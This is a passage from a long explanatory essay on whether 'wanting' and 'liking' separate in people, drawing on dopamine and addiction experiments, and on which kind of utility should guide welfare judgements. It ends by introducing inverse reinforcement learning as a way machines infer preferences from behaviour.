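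These patients are the nearest human counterpart to the rats that pressed a lever harder after amphetamine. But the drugs affect only some patients this way, and a patient who says that gambling is no more fun than it used to be is relying partly on memory. Aumann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Effects of Stimulated Dopamine Release and D2-like Receptor Displacement*, still listed the effect of a sudden dopamine release on such patients' mood as unknown.

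### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

Some drug users will work for a dose they cannot feel. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, Marian Fischman let cocaine users earn intravenous infusions by pressing either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a very low dose of cocaine. The dose produced no feelings of pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave only saline. They often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine they described as a placebo, although they would not work for a real placebo.

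Robinson and Berridge regard these as cases of "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The results show that people can pursue a drug without feeling any pleasure they can report. They are weaker evidence that "wanting" can separate from "liking", because "liking" in the technical sense can also be unconscious. The low dose might have caused a slight "liking" reaction that the users did not notice, and neither experiment had a way to detect one. The drug might also have strengthened the habit of pressing one button, which would not require "wanting".

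Piotr Winkielman's experiments with unseen faces raise the same difficulty. He and his colleagues showed ordinary adults happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see. According to Robinson and Berridge, the faces changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards, even though they noticed neither the faces nor any emotional reaction in themselves. But a happy face may have caused an unnoticed pleasant reaction that made the drink seem more attractive, in which case "liking" and "wanting" rose together, both outside awareness. The experiment is still useful because its participants were not addicted to anything. It shows that something other than the reasons people can state may influence how much they want a drink.

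Unconscious "wanting" could explain why some people relapse without strong cravings, but addicts are more often aware of their cravings. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Craving is therefore a useful warning sign, but this association does not show whether people crave the drug because a cue has triggered "wanting", because they expect to enjoy it or because they feel ill without it.

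### Relief as a rival explanation

Someone who no longer enjoys a drug may still have good reason to take it if he feels much worse without it. *Opponent-process theory* explains addiction this way. According to the theory, a drug first produces a pleasant reaction, which the brain counters with an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the pleasant reaction stays the same while the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer.

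Suppose, with invented scores, that a drug's pleasant reaction is worth 6 and the opposing reaction is −1 at first, so a new user feels 5. After months of use, the opposing reaction has grown to −5 and persists between doses. A dose now brings the user only to 1, which is barely pleasant, but that is still 6 points better than the −5 he would feel without it.

An addict's decision utility for a drug could therefore match the improvement he correctly expects from it, without any excess "wanting". A low rating of the drug's pleasure is not enough to show that he wants it more than its effects on his feelings justify. A researcher also needs to know how he would have felt without it.

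Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress, but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction. If it were, relieving the distress should cure the addiction. They cite a study that observed cocaine users for 28 days and found fairly mild, short-lived withdrawal symptoms and no sign of lasting mood problems. Another study described people with alcohol use disorder who drank excessively without significant withdrawal symptoms or low mood. These drinkers are evidence against relief as a general explanation, but they still enjoyed the alcohol, so they are not examples of wanting without liking.

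The two explanations can also apply to the same person. Opioid withdrawal reportedly makes drug cues more attractive and strengthens the brain's response to them. A user in withdrawal may therefore want relief and also "want" the drug more when he sees a reminder of it. Robinson and Berridge cite several recent studies in which addicted people's wanting did not match their liking. Their incentive-sensitization theory predicts this mismatch, but the need for relief could also explain it, unless the researchers tested people who were not in distress.

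Researchers also disagree about what happens to dopamine in addiction. Nora Volkow and George Koob have argued that repeated drug use weakens dopamine signalling and so reduces the pleasure users get from the drug. According to incentive-sensitization theory, users instead crave the drug more because their dopamine system overreacts to drug cues. Robinson and Berridge object that Volkow and Koob still treat dopamine as a source of pleasure. The normal pleasure ratings from people with suppressed dopamine support this objection, at least for the drugs and sweet tastes tested.

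### Evidence that dopamine affects pleasure

A study of music had a different result. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues tested 27 healthy people in three sessions, once each on levodopa (which the body converts into dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors), and a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one was given in each session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure of the music and the motivation to hear it again, and risperidone reduced both.

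*Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, a summary from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, describes an experiment in which participants heard their own favourite songs and ten pop singles by performers such as Katy Perry and One Direction. They rated their pleasure during and after each song, and offered some of their own money to buy it. The experimenters also recorded chills and changes in skin conductance, which indicate emotional arousal. Risperidone impaired participants' ability to experience chills, and they offered more money under levodopa than under risperidone.

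Arousal explains part of this. When the same participants won or lost money in a separate task, their arousal was also higher under levodopa and lower under risperidone, so the skin measurements do not reflect pleasure alone. Risperidone also blocks receptors for serotonin, another brain chemical, but this would not explain why levodopa had the opposite effect. Neither point explains why participants' reported enjoyment changed.

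A better explanation for why the results for music and sugar differ is that enjoying music involves anticipation. Much of the pleasure of a song may come from waiting for the chorus and then hearing it. If dopamine makes people look forward to the chorus more, it could also make the song more enjoyable. A drop of sugar on the tongue offers much less to look forward to. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. For now, the evidence that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine is good for sweet tastes and less complete for drugs, and the one experiment on music contradicts the claim.

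A longer experiment seems at first to support Ferreri. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy volunteers the dopamine blocker amisulpride for one week and a placebo for another, in random order. While on the drug, the 25 people who completed this part scored worse on a clinical scale covering motivation, pleasure, emotional expression and speech. Osugo and colleagues say the drug impaired all of these, including "hedonic experience".

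The separate parts of the scale do not support such a broad conclusion. The drug clearly flattened people's emotional expression (p = 0.007) and made them speak less (p = 0.01), but the changes in pleasure (p = 0.35) and motivation (p = 0.18) were small enough to be due to chance. People whose total scores worsened most also tended to develop more stiffness and slowness of movement (a correlation of 0.62), and stiffness can make a face look unemotional. With 25 people, the experiment can't rule out a loss of pleasure, but it didn't find one. It also found no clear loss of motivation, so it doesn't support the claim that dopamine affects only "wanting" either.

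### Effort, ratings and faces in one experiment

Korb and colleagues tried to copy the rat experiments more closely by measuring effort, ratings and facial reactions together. They gave each of 131 healthy volunteers one dose of amisulpride, naltrexone (which blocks opioid receptors) or a placebo. The rewards were sweet milk, with varying amounts of chocolate flavour, and gentle forearm strokes from an experimenter of the same sex. Each volunteer first ranked three milks and three speeds of stroking.

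At the start of each trial, a screen showed the volunteer which reward he could win, either his first or second choice, and he rated how much he wanted it. He then squeezed a handgrip, and the harder he squeezed relative to his own maximum, the better his chance of getting that reward instead of his least favourite. Afterwards he rated how much he liked what he got. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

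The average effort, with each person's maximum set at 100, was:

| | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Touch | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |

Both drugs reduced the effort people made for milk but had no clear effect on their effort for touch. The three groups had similar maximum grip strength, so the drugs had not simply made people weaker. The difference between milk and touch is also evidence against a general loss of energy, at least for amisulpride.

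Neither drug lowered liking ratings. For amisulpride, the plausible range of effects was from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, while people's first and second choices differed by 3.2 points, so a large loss of pleasure at this dose is unlikely. However, the volunteers took a modest dose of 400 milligrams. Amisulpride reduces dopamine signalling at 400 milligrams or more but can increase it at 300 or less. Korb and colleagues argue that the fall in effort suggests the drug had the intended effect.

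Naltrexone's lack of effect is harder to explain, because opioids are supposed to increase "liking". Korb and colleagues point to other experiments in which naloxone, another opioid blocker, reduced men's reported pleasure in erotic pictures, and an opioid made people rate the most attractive faces higher. Ratings can therefore sometimes detect a change in pleasure. The milks all contained the same amounts of fat and sugar, which may have left little for opioids to affect.

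### What ratings, effort and faces measure

In Korb's experiment, effort fell but ratings of wanting did not. If effort measured "wanting", the ratings did not reflect its decline. Remco Havermans raised this kind of problem in 2011, and Eva Pool and colleagues examined it in a systematic review in 2016. Someone asked how much he wants a food may instead estimate how good it will taste. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2026 review, therefore distinguishes incentive salience from anticipatory pleasure, the conscious expectation of enjoying something.

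Agreement between people's ratings of wanting and liking is poor evidence that the brain has only one mechanism for both. If a researcher asks the man with the bowl of crisps how much he wants the next one, he might say "not much", because he is thinking of his dinner or expects the crisp to be greasy, and then eat it. His answer reports his cognitive wanting or his predicted utility. A researcher who treats it as "wanting" will conclude that his wanting and liking are both low. Another person may give identical ratings because he understands both questions as asking how much he likes crisps.

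Effort depends less on how people interpret a question, but other things affect it. People squeeze harder for a reward they expect to enjoy more, and may also squeeze hard to please the experimenter or because they enjoy the challenge. In Korb's experiment, they squeezed less as the session went on. Effort therefore reflects decision utility as a whole more closely than "wanting" in particular.

A better measure is the extra effort that a cue produces, as in Wyvell and Berridge's experiment with rats. Korb and colleagues cite a study that used a similar task with healthy volunteers and found that blocking dopamine receptors disrupted their motivation, though they describe the drug effects as relatively small. This is direct evidence that dopamine contributes to cue-triggered motivation in people who are not addicted, but it does not show that the cues made them pursue something they did not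 enjoy.

Facial muscle activity is the closest human equivalent of a rat's tongue movements. In Korb's experiment, people given a placebo tended to smile more at rewards they rated higher, while people given naltrexone tended to smile less at them, which would fit a loss of "liking". The difference among the three groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a second statistical method supported a difference between naltrexone and placebo. The amisulpride group fell between the other two and did not differ clearly from either. The experiment therefore does not establish that blocking opioids affects smiling while blocking dopamine does not.

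Smiles also have causes other than pleasure. The smiling muscle can contract in response to something very unpleasant. Korb and colleagues matched milk and touch for pleasantness, but the muscle was about twice as active for milk. A drug could also make the face less expressive without making the reward less enjoyable. In *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, people who took amisulpride or naltrexone still copied happy and angry expressions normally, which gives some reassurance. But Osugo's volunteers became less expressive after a week of amisulpride, so the reassurance may apply only to single doses. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, morphine, which activates opioid receptors instead of blocking them, had no significant effect on either facial reactions to touch or effort to obtain it.

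Reaction-time tests avoid asking people what they feel. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort items such as flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of attitude. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, point out that the test measures how people evaluate things, which is closer to liking than to wanting.

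In two meta-analyses, the average correlations between such scores and behaviour were only 0.27 and 0.14, partly because of a flaw in the test. People can finish the easier version quickly by sorting everything into pleasant and unpleasant, without noticing which items are flowers. Differences in how much they use this shortcut then look like differences in attitude. A weak correlation between a measure of liking and behaviour may therefore reflect a bad measure rather than a separation between wanting and liking.

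### Rolls's objection and ordinary choice

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls holds that the same reward value normally drives both motivation and pleasure. Much of the evidence that wanting and liking separate in people comes from drug users, patients with Parkinson's disease and volunteers who took dopamine blockers.

If an injury or a drug can separate two functions, this suggests that different brain systems support them, including in healthy people. It doesn't show how often the functions separate when the brain is working normally. A car's brakes and steering are separate systems, for example, but most drivers never find one working without the other.

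Rolls does allow for actions that bring little pleasure, since he thinks habits involve much less emotion than actions aimed at a goal. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) describes several routes from a reward to an action, including one that depends on the goal's value and one through the basal ganglia that produces habits. The man might finish his crisps out of habit, without any special "wanting" for them.

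But part of Rolls's case depends on his definitions. He defines a reward as anything a person or animal will work for, and an emotion as a state produced by receiving or losing a reward. Fischman's cocaine users worked for a dose they couldn't feel, so by his definition the dose was a reward. If Rolls adds that they must have had a corresponding emotional state, he assumes what the experiment was designed to test. If he doesn't, his theory allows motivation without conscious pleasure, which is close to what Berridge and Robinson claim.

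Studying people with depression lets researchers test whether wanting and liking separate, without giving anyone a drug that alters dopamine. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy people to rate snacks, first from pictures and then as they saw, smelled and tasted them. When rating the pictures, the patients wanted the snacks about five points less than the healthy group did on a 100-point scale, but their liking ratings were similar. Once the snacks were in front of them, the difference in wanting disappeared, and the patients enjoyed eating them as much as the healthy group did.

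This suggests that the patients' wanting ratings did not depend only on how much they expected to like the snacks, since the wanting and liking ratings should then have shown the same pattern. But the evidence for the initial difference in wanting is weak (p = 0.046), and Schulz and colleagues calculate that the data are only about twice as likely if the difference is real as if it is not. There is stronger evidence that depression did not make people enjoy the food less. Depression may also affect many things besides "wanting", such as how easily a person imagines eating a snack from a picture.

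The same experiment raises doubts about the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale, a questionnaire clinicians often use to assess people's capacity for enjoyment. Participants with worse scores wanted the pictured snacks less, but did not like the snacks less when they ate them. The questionnaire asks people to remember or imagine pleasant experiences, so it may measure their anticipation of pleasure more than the pleasure they feel.

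Brain scans offer another way to study people who are not addicted. In Sambuco and Versace's *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), 23 volunteers saw pictures of food in red or yellow frames. The colour showed whether they could have some orange juice. The nucleus accumbens responded much more strongly to pictures that signalled juice than to those that did not, and it also responded more strongly to them than to erotic or gory pictures. When the juice arrived, the strongest response was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

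Sambuco and Versace see this as consistent with a distinction between wanting and liking. It would also be consistent with a single value passing through different regions as the person first anticipated the juice and then drank it. Only the pictures that offered juice required a decision and a button press, which may have contributed to the response in the accumbens. The volunteers did not rate how much they enjoyed the juice, so the scans can't show that anyone wanted it more than they liked it.

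The case that wanting and liking separate in ordinary choice is still modest. There is reasonable evidence that the two depend on partly separate mechanisms in people, and some evidence that cues can influence healthy people's efforts through dopamine. But in Korb's experiment, people worked harder for the rewards they wanted more, and also liked those rewards more, as Rolls would expect. None of these experiments measured how often healthy people pursue something more than their expected enjoyment warrants.

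To test the man with the crisps more directly, an experimenter could ask him how much he expects to enjoy the next crisp, then either leave the bowl in view or cover it, keeping the crisps equally easy to reach. If he ate more when he could see them but did not expect or report any more enjoyment, "wanting" would be a better explanation than a mistaken prediction. To rule out habit as well, the experimenter could use a cue that he had learned to associate with crisps without ever practising reaching for them when it appeared.

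## The dispute over which utility should count, 1997 to 2024

Even if an experimenter found that the man really does eat crisps he doesn't expect to enjoy, a doctor or a government still wouldn't know whether to try to improve his choices or his enjoyment. Economists and philosophers disagree about that, most sharply about people who choose something unpleasant and don't regret it.

A woman might spend two weeks climbing a high mountain, cold, sick and frightened nearly all the time, and come home glad that she went. Suppose her invented scores average −3 over 200 waking hours on the mountain, and would have averaged 2 on a beach. The total utility of the climb is then −600, compared with 400 for the beach, but she would choose the climb again.

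### Experienced utility as a guide to policy

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore whether economists could judge public projects by how people feel rather than what they prefer. To value something without a market price, such as a quiet street, economists often ask people what they would pay for it. People's answers depend on how much they expect to enjoy it, and Kahneman and Sugden argue that people misjudge this because they underestimate how much they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the *focusing illusion*).

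For example, a council might have to choose between opening up a river view and speeding up a bus route. A resident asked about the view imagines looking at it, and offers to pay more for it than for the faster bus. But suppose she looks at the view for five minutes a day and it improves her mood by three points, a gain of 15 point-minutes. The faster bus replaces 20 minutes of travel at a mood of −1 with 20 minutes at home at a mood of 2, a gain of 60 point-minutes. A council using data on how people feel through the day, such as the Day Reconstruction Method provides, would favour the bus.

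The argument works well here because both projects are meant to make daily life more pleasant. In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues had limited their theory to cases like this, in which "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant standard. They also denied that their findings supported paternalism. The findings weaken one common argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them, but they thought there were better arguments, such as the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power.

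Their theory therefore doesn't imply that the climber made a mistake. Her low total shows that she chose badly if she went because a brochure had promised her fun, but not if she went to reach the summit, because the theory doesn't cover whether reaching it was worth the suffering.

In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) doubts there is much evidence that choices and experience diverge. He cites a 2013 study by Carter and McBride, which found that people's feelings about gains and losses often follow the same S-shaped curve as their choices. In 2017 Akay and colleagues compared the preferences of British households with their reported well-being and found the two very similar on average. But two curves can have the same shape even if people choose the wrong option, and people can make serious errors in particular situations even if their preferences and well-being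 agree on average.

Mitrouchev also argues that researchers can call a choice a mistake only if they know what the person would have chosen without the error. In the cold-water experiment, nearly everyone who compared descriptions of the trials preferred the shorter one, which is a reasonable substitute for that knowledge.

### Objections to adding up moments

Mitrouchev's main philosophical objections are to *separability*, the axiom that improving a part of an episode improves the whole, and to *time neutrality*, which gives a feeling the same weight whenever it occurs.

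Mitrouchev argues against separability with the example of John, who likes football and beer. If John plays first, he scores the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he scores the beer 5 and the game −3, because he has to run on a full stomach, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that order matters, and suggests that the theory may need to require enough time between episodes that they don't affect each other. But the lower scores already reflect the order, as in the example of the walk after a morning of tennis.

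Separability is harder to defend when the feelings stay the same and only their order changes. Suppose one life has four equal periods scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another has the same scores in reverse. The scores already include hope, disappointment and any pleasure in seeing things improve. Both lives total 20, but many people would prefer the one that gets better.

Kahneman discussed a similar case of a man who wins $500 and $10,000 and then suddenly dies. It seems better for him to win the $500 first, because he would hardly enjoy it after the larger prize. But Kahneman saw no compelling reason for an observer to care about the order of the pleasures themselves, knowing only that the man had a small one and a large one before he died. Someone who still prefers the improving life must value something besides how each moment feels. That preference is a good reason to doubt that only feelings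 matter, but it doesn't show that the theory adds them up incorrectly.

Mitrouchev argues against time neutrality with the example of a man who feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. Mitrouchev thinks the man could reasonably give these times different weights. But if the man gives the evening more weight because he enjoys the cat, he counts that enjoyment twice, since the 7 already includes it. If he instead believes that pain matters more than pleasure, the general form of the theory can rescale the scores before adding them. Eight hours at −2 and three hours at 7 add up to 5, or to −11 if pain counts double, and neither calculation gives a feeling extra weight because of when it occurs.

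The philosopher Derek Parfit defended time neutrality in 1984 by imagining a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain, and he says the same of pain that is more than a year away. But he accepts that someone can have a good reason to choose the worse of two pains, such as penance or a wish to become tougher, and the climber might have such a reason.

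Read raises a more practical difficulty. Before researchers use total utility to say that someone chose badly, they must judge that they have measured everything that matters about the episode. He proposes two conditions for this. One is *comprehensiveness*, meaning the measurement must capture everything the person feels. A guest asked how happy he is at a party may report only how much he is enjoying the party and leave out his worry about a medical test. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

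Read's other condition is *personal independence*, meaning that the episode could be inserted into a life without changing anything else. A safari fails because people look forward to it and tell stories about it afterwards. A colonoscopy can fail too. Read had a painful one as a PhD student, and remembering it still makes him double up in fear. He hasn't been able to think of any episode that meets the condition, and concludes that the theory may apply to very few cases or none.

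Later feelings could make the climb better for the woman than the beach. Suppose she thinks about the climb for half an hour a week, and feels four points better during that time than she otherwise would. She gains two points a week, so she would need almost ten years to make up the 1,000 points by which the beach was better. Whether the climb was worse for her, even judged only by feelings, depends on how long she lives and how often she remembers it.

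But Read's condition is stricter than necessary for comparing two episodes, because researchers need to know only whether the after-effects differ enough to reverse the ranking. With the invented cold-water scores, the long trial causes 17 more points of pain but leaves a milder memory. It would be better overall only if that memory prevented more than 17 points of later discomfort, which is hard to believe of a minute and a half in cold water. A bad memory of a colonoscopy could matter much more, since it may cause years of dread or lead the patient to avoid a later examination that would have found a cancer. Total utility is therefore a safer standard for brief experiments than for many of the medical decisions they were meant to inform.

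### Wanting things other than pleasure

Even a perfect measure of feelings might leave out something important. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, according to legend, struggled all his life to master painting and received no reward for it. His total utility may have been lower than that of many people with unremarkable lives, but he might still have preferred his own life to a happy, unremarkable one.

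Robert Nozick had made a more general argument in 1974. He asked whether people would want to spend their lives connected to a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked best. Mitrouchev summarises Nozick's three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't any kind of person. And the machine would confine them to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. The machine could give the climber the feeling of reaching the summit without the cold and sickness, but she may refuse because she wants to climb the mountain.

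If people wanted only pleasure, they would have no reason to refuse a machine that worked perfectly. People might refuse for other reasons, though, such as distrust of the machine or fear of a drastic change. The example also doesn't show how often people give up happiness for something else in ordinary life.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried to measure whether people would choose what they thought would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each scenario offered two options. In one scenario, the options were a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would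 make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average but differed more often on some important decisions. The table leaves out students who expected both options to make them equally happy.

| Options | Answers differed | Most common difference |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 17% | Happier visiting, but would save the money (12%) |
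| More sleep or more income | 24% | Happier with more sleep, but would take the income (23%) |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | Happier at the sociable college, but would choose the selective one (22%) |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% | Happier following the interest, but would choose the career (35%) |

Carelessness alone should have produced differences about equally often in each direction, but only 3 per cent of the students said they would choose the career that interested them even though they thought the practical one would make them happier. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

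The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Apart from their own happiness, the aspects most closely associated with their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor, explaining 38 per cent of the variation in choices within each scenario, while the other 11 aspects together explained 21 per cent. All 12 explained 41 per cent, so the other aspects added only a little on average.

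Bad forecasting can't explain why a student would choose the practical career while expecting it to make him less happy. Such choices are good evidence that people don't always choose what they think will make them happiest. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues think that people often make a mistake they call *lay rationalism*, giving too little weight to feelings and too much to things that look like sound reasons, such as pay. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that the choices aren't mistakes and that scientists have misinterpreted what people want. The survey can't distinguish a student who values a secure career from one who only thinks he ought to.

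The survey may also exaggerate the gap, because people who hear both questions may assume their answers should differ. When Benjamin and colleagues repeated some of the scenarios with a separate group answering each question, the average gap between the proportions favouring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The choices were also all hypothetical. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same team studied a real decision, surveying medical students who had just submitted their rankings of the hospital programmes where they hoped to train. The trade-offs in these rankings also differed from those in the students' predictions of their well-being, so the earlier result wasn't only a product of hypothetical choices.

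### Memory and satisfaction with life

Kahneman came to doubt that people want what he had been measuring. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He now thought they wanted to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell about themselves.

He had considered a similar idea with Sugden in 2005. They wrote that a person could see life as a stock of good and bad memories instead of a flow of experiences, and compared memory to a photograph album rather than a home movie. Someone who wants good memories may plan a different life from someone who wants to enjoy as many hours as possible. The first person might choose two weeks on a mountain over two weeks on a beach that would be pleasant but soon forgotten.

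Mitrouchev considers a patient who has had both a short and a long colonoscopy and remembers the long one as milder. The doctor should repeat the short procedure if the standard is total utility, but the long one if the standard is memory, even though it will hurt more in total. Mitrouchev argues that people who think only experience matters can't dismiss the patient's memory for being false, because they should also be content with the false beliefs that Nozick's machine would produce. But they can still object that acting on the false memory will cause the patient more pain.

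Read suggests another way to take memory into account. Kahneman used to tell the story of a man who loved a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the end. Kahneman said the screech had ruined the man's memory of the music but not his experience of it. Read points out that the man will keep feeling disappointed whenever he remembers it, and that these feelings are experiences too. This is a reason to include how memories feel in total utility, but not to use memories to judge how much the original episode hurt.

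Kahneman's remark also conflates remembered utility with life satisfaction, which depends partly on achieving goals, meeting expectations and comparing well with other people. The climber might remember the climb as horrible but be more satisfied with her life because she did it. Some evidence suggests that satisfaction is closer to what people pursue. Among the Denver patients, choices differed from predicted life satisfaction in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for each of two measures of happiness.

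But the fact that people pursue satisfaction doesn't make it the best measure of how well their lives are going. Someone in a miserable job may be satisfied because he has stopped expecting anything better. The focusing illusion could affect judgements of satisfaction too, since the climber may rate her life more highly if she has just been showing friends her photographs. Kahneman still thought society should try to reduce suffering, which he considered a less controversial aim than making people happier. Experienced utility could therefore remain a good guide to relieving pain even if people care more about satisfaction when they plan their lives.

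Mitrouchev suggests judging lives partly by things that don't depend on feelings, such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central human capabilities, which includes bodily health, play and control over one's environment. The man in the miserable job would then count as badly off even if he was satisfied. But someone has to draw up the list and decide what to do when its items conflict, as when the climber risked her health for an achievement.

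Mitrouchev also offers an argument for returning to choices. If people choose what they remember most fondly, and memory is what matters to them, then their choices show what is good for them. The argument fails when choices don't follow memory, as when a man remembers that the last crisps in the bowl are greasy, expects no pleasure from them and eats them anyway.

### Choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel, whose model of addiction treated cue-triggered drug use as a mistake, proposed a more general standard in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), based on choices rather than feelings. Under this standard, option A is better for a person than option B if he never chooses B when both are available. If he sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, depending on circumstances that don't change the options themselves, neither counts as better. An analyst can disregard a choice only with evidence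 that the person misunderstood what he was choosing, as when a tourist looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus.

Suppose the man says at noon that he will eat no crisps that evening, but at eight he eats them because the bowl is in front of him. Neither eating nor abstaining counts as better for him unless the analyst has grounds to disregard one of these choices. Abstaining is better if the evening choice was an error, and eating is better if the noon choice was, perhaps because he had forgotten how good the crisps were.

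Mitrouchev associates Bernheim and Rangel with the view that people make mistakes whenever they depart from the norms of rational choice. Their 2009 standard is more cautious, because under it inconsistency alone doesn't prove an error, but it often gives no answer.

It is particularly hard to apply to "wanting". A false forecast of pleasure, as in their earlier model of addiction, is clearly an error. But if Berridge is right, the man may correctly expect a greasy crisp and still feel drawn to it, without having misunderstood anything. An analyst could still say that a pull towards something he neither enjoys nor has any reason to want shouldn't count in judging his welfare, and many addicts would probably agree. But this is a judgement about what makes a life go well, which research on dopamine can't establish.

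Bernheim and Rangel's standard is less likely to count the climber's choice as a mistake, because her suffering is not evidence of an error if she knew what the mountain would be like. But she might book the climb at home and, on the third day, accept a guide's offer to take her down. Her choices would then conflict, and without evidence that one of them was mistaken, the standard wouldn't rank climbing above going home.

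Neuroeconomists study how the brain makes economic choices, and some have hoped to measure utility there directly. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, argues against basing the analysis of decisions on a neural measure of utility. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, agrees with Fumagalli that neural utility has added another concept to interpret without making decision utility or experienced utility more precise.

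Petracca describes experiments that show the difficulty. When monkeys moved their eyes to choose a drink of juice, neurons in one part of the brain responded to the value of making a particular movement. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to the value of the juice, whatever movement the monkey had to make. Researchers have since found signals related to value in many regions, and choices based on habit or moral values don't seem to rely on the orbitofrontal cortex.

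An economist looking for true utility would have to decide which of these signals to use. If a signal perfectly predicted what people chose, it would be a new measure of decision utility, but it wouldn't show that they had chosen well. One that perfectly tracked pleasure would show what was best for them only if pleasure was already the right standard, so it wouldn't help decide whether the climber should have gone to the beach.

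### Opportunity without a true preference

Robert Sugden doubts that economists need to know what is best for people. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they happen to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticised economists for assuming that everyone has an inner rational agent whose true preferences would appear if errors were removed. If cafeteria customers take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, there may be no fact about which they truly prefer.

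Sugden's standard would give the climber the opportunity to book her trip, turn back on the third day and try again next year. Nobody would have to decide whether her suffering was worth it. The standard also prevents officials from presenting their own preferences as other people's true ones, which is one way they could abuse the power that Kahneman and colleagues worried about.

Sugden's appeal to opportunity is less attractive when people want fewer opportunities. The addict in Bernheim and Rangel's model stays away from a party because he expects to take drugs if he goes. The man with the crisps might ask a friend to lock them in a cupboard. A defender of Sugden could count the chance to lock up the crisps as one more opportunity, but using it takes away the same man's opportunity to eat them an hour later. If he then demands the key, his friend has to decide which request to respect,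 and can't do so by appealing to opportunity alone.

A doctor deciding how to end a colonoscopy faces a similar problem. She could let the patient choose between the usual procedure and a longer one with a gentler ending. But if patients resemble the people in the cold-water studies, most will choose the shorter procedure if they have only read descriptions of the two, and the longer one if they have experienced both. Patients may have no true preference for her to discover, but she still has to decide whether to ask them before or after they have had both procedures.

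## What a machine recovers when it infers wants from behaviour or affect, 2000 to 2026

A programmer who wants a machine to act on people's preferences often has only a record of what they did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a *reward function* from such a record, which scores how good each action is for the person in each situation. If people pursue things they don't enjoy, these scores can match their choices but misrepresent how much they enjoy what they chose.

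### Running a choice rule backwards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and a program learns by trial and error how to get as much of it as possible. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions two harder cases, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what reward to write down. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from behaviour. The program guesses a reward function and works out how someone maximising it would behave. It compares this with what people did and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible.

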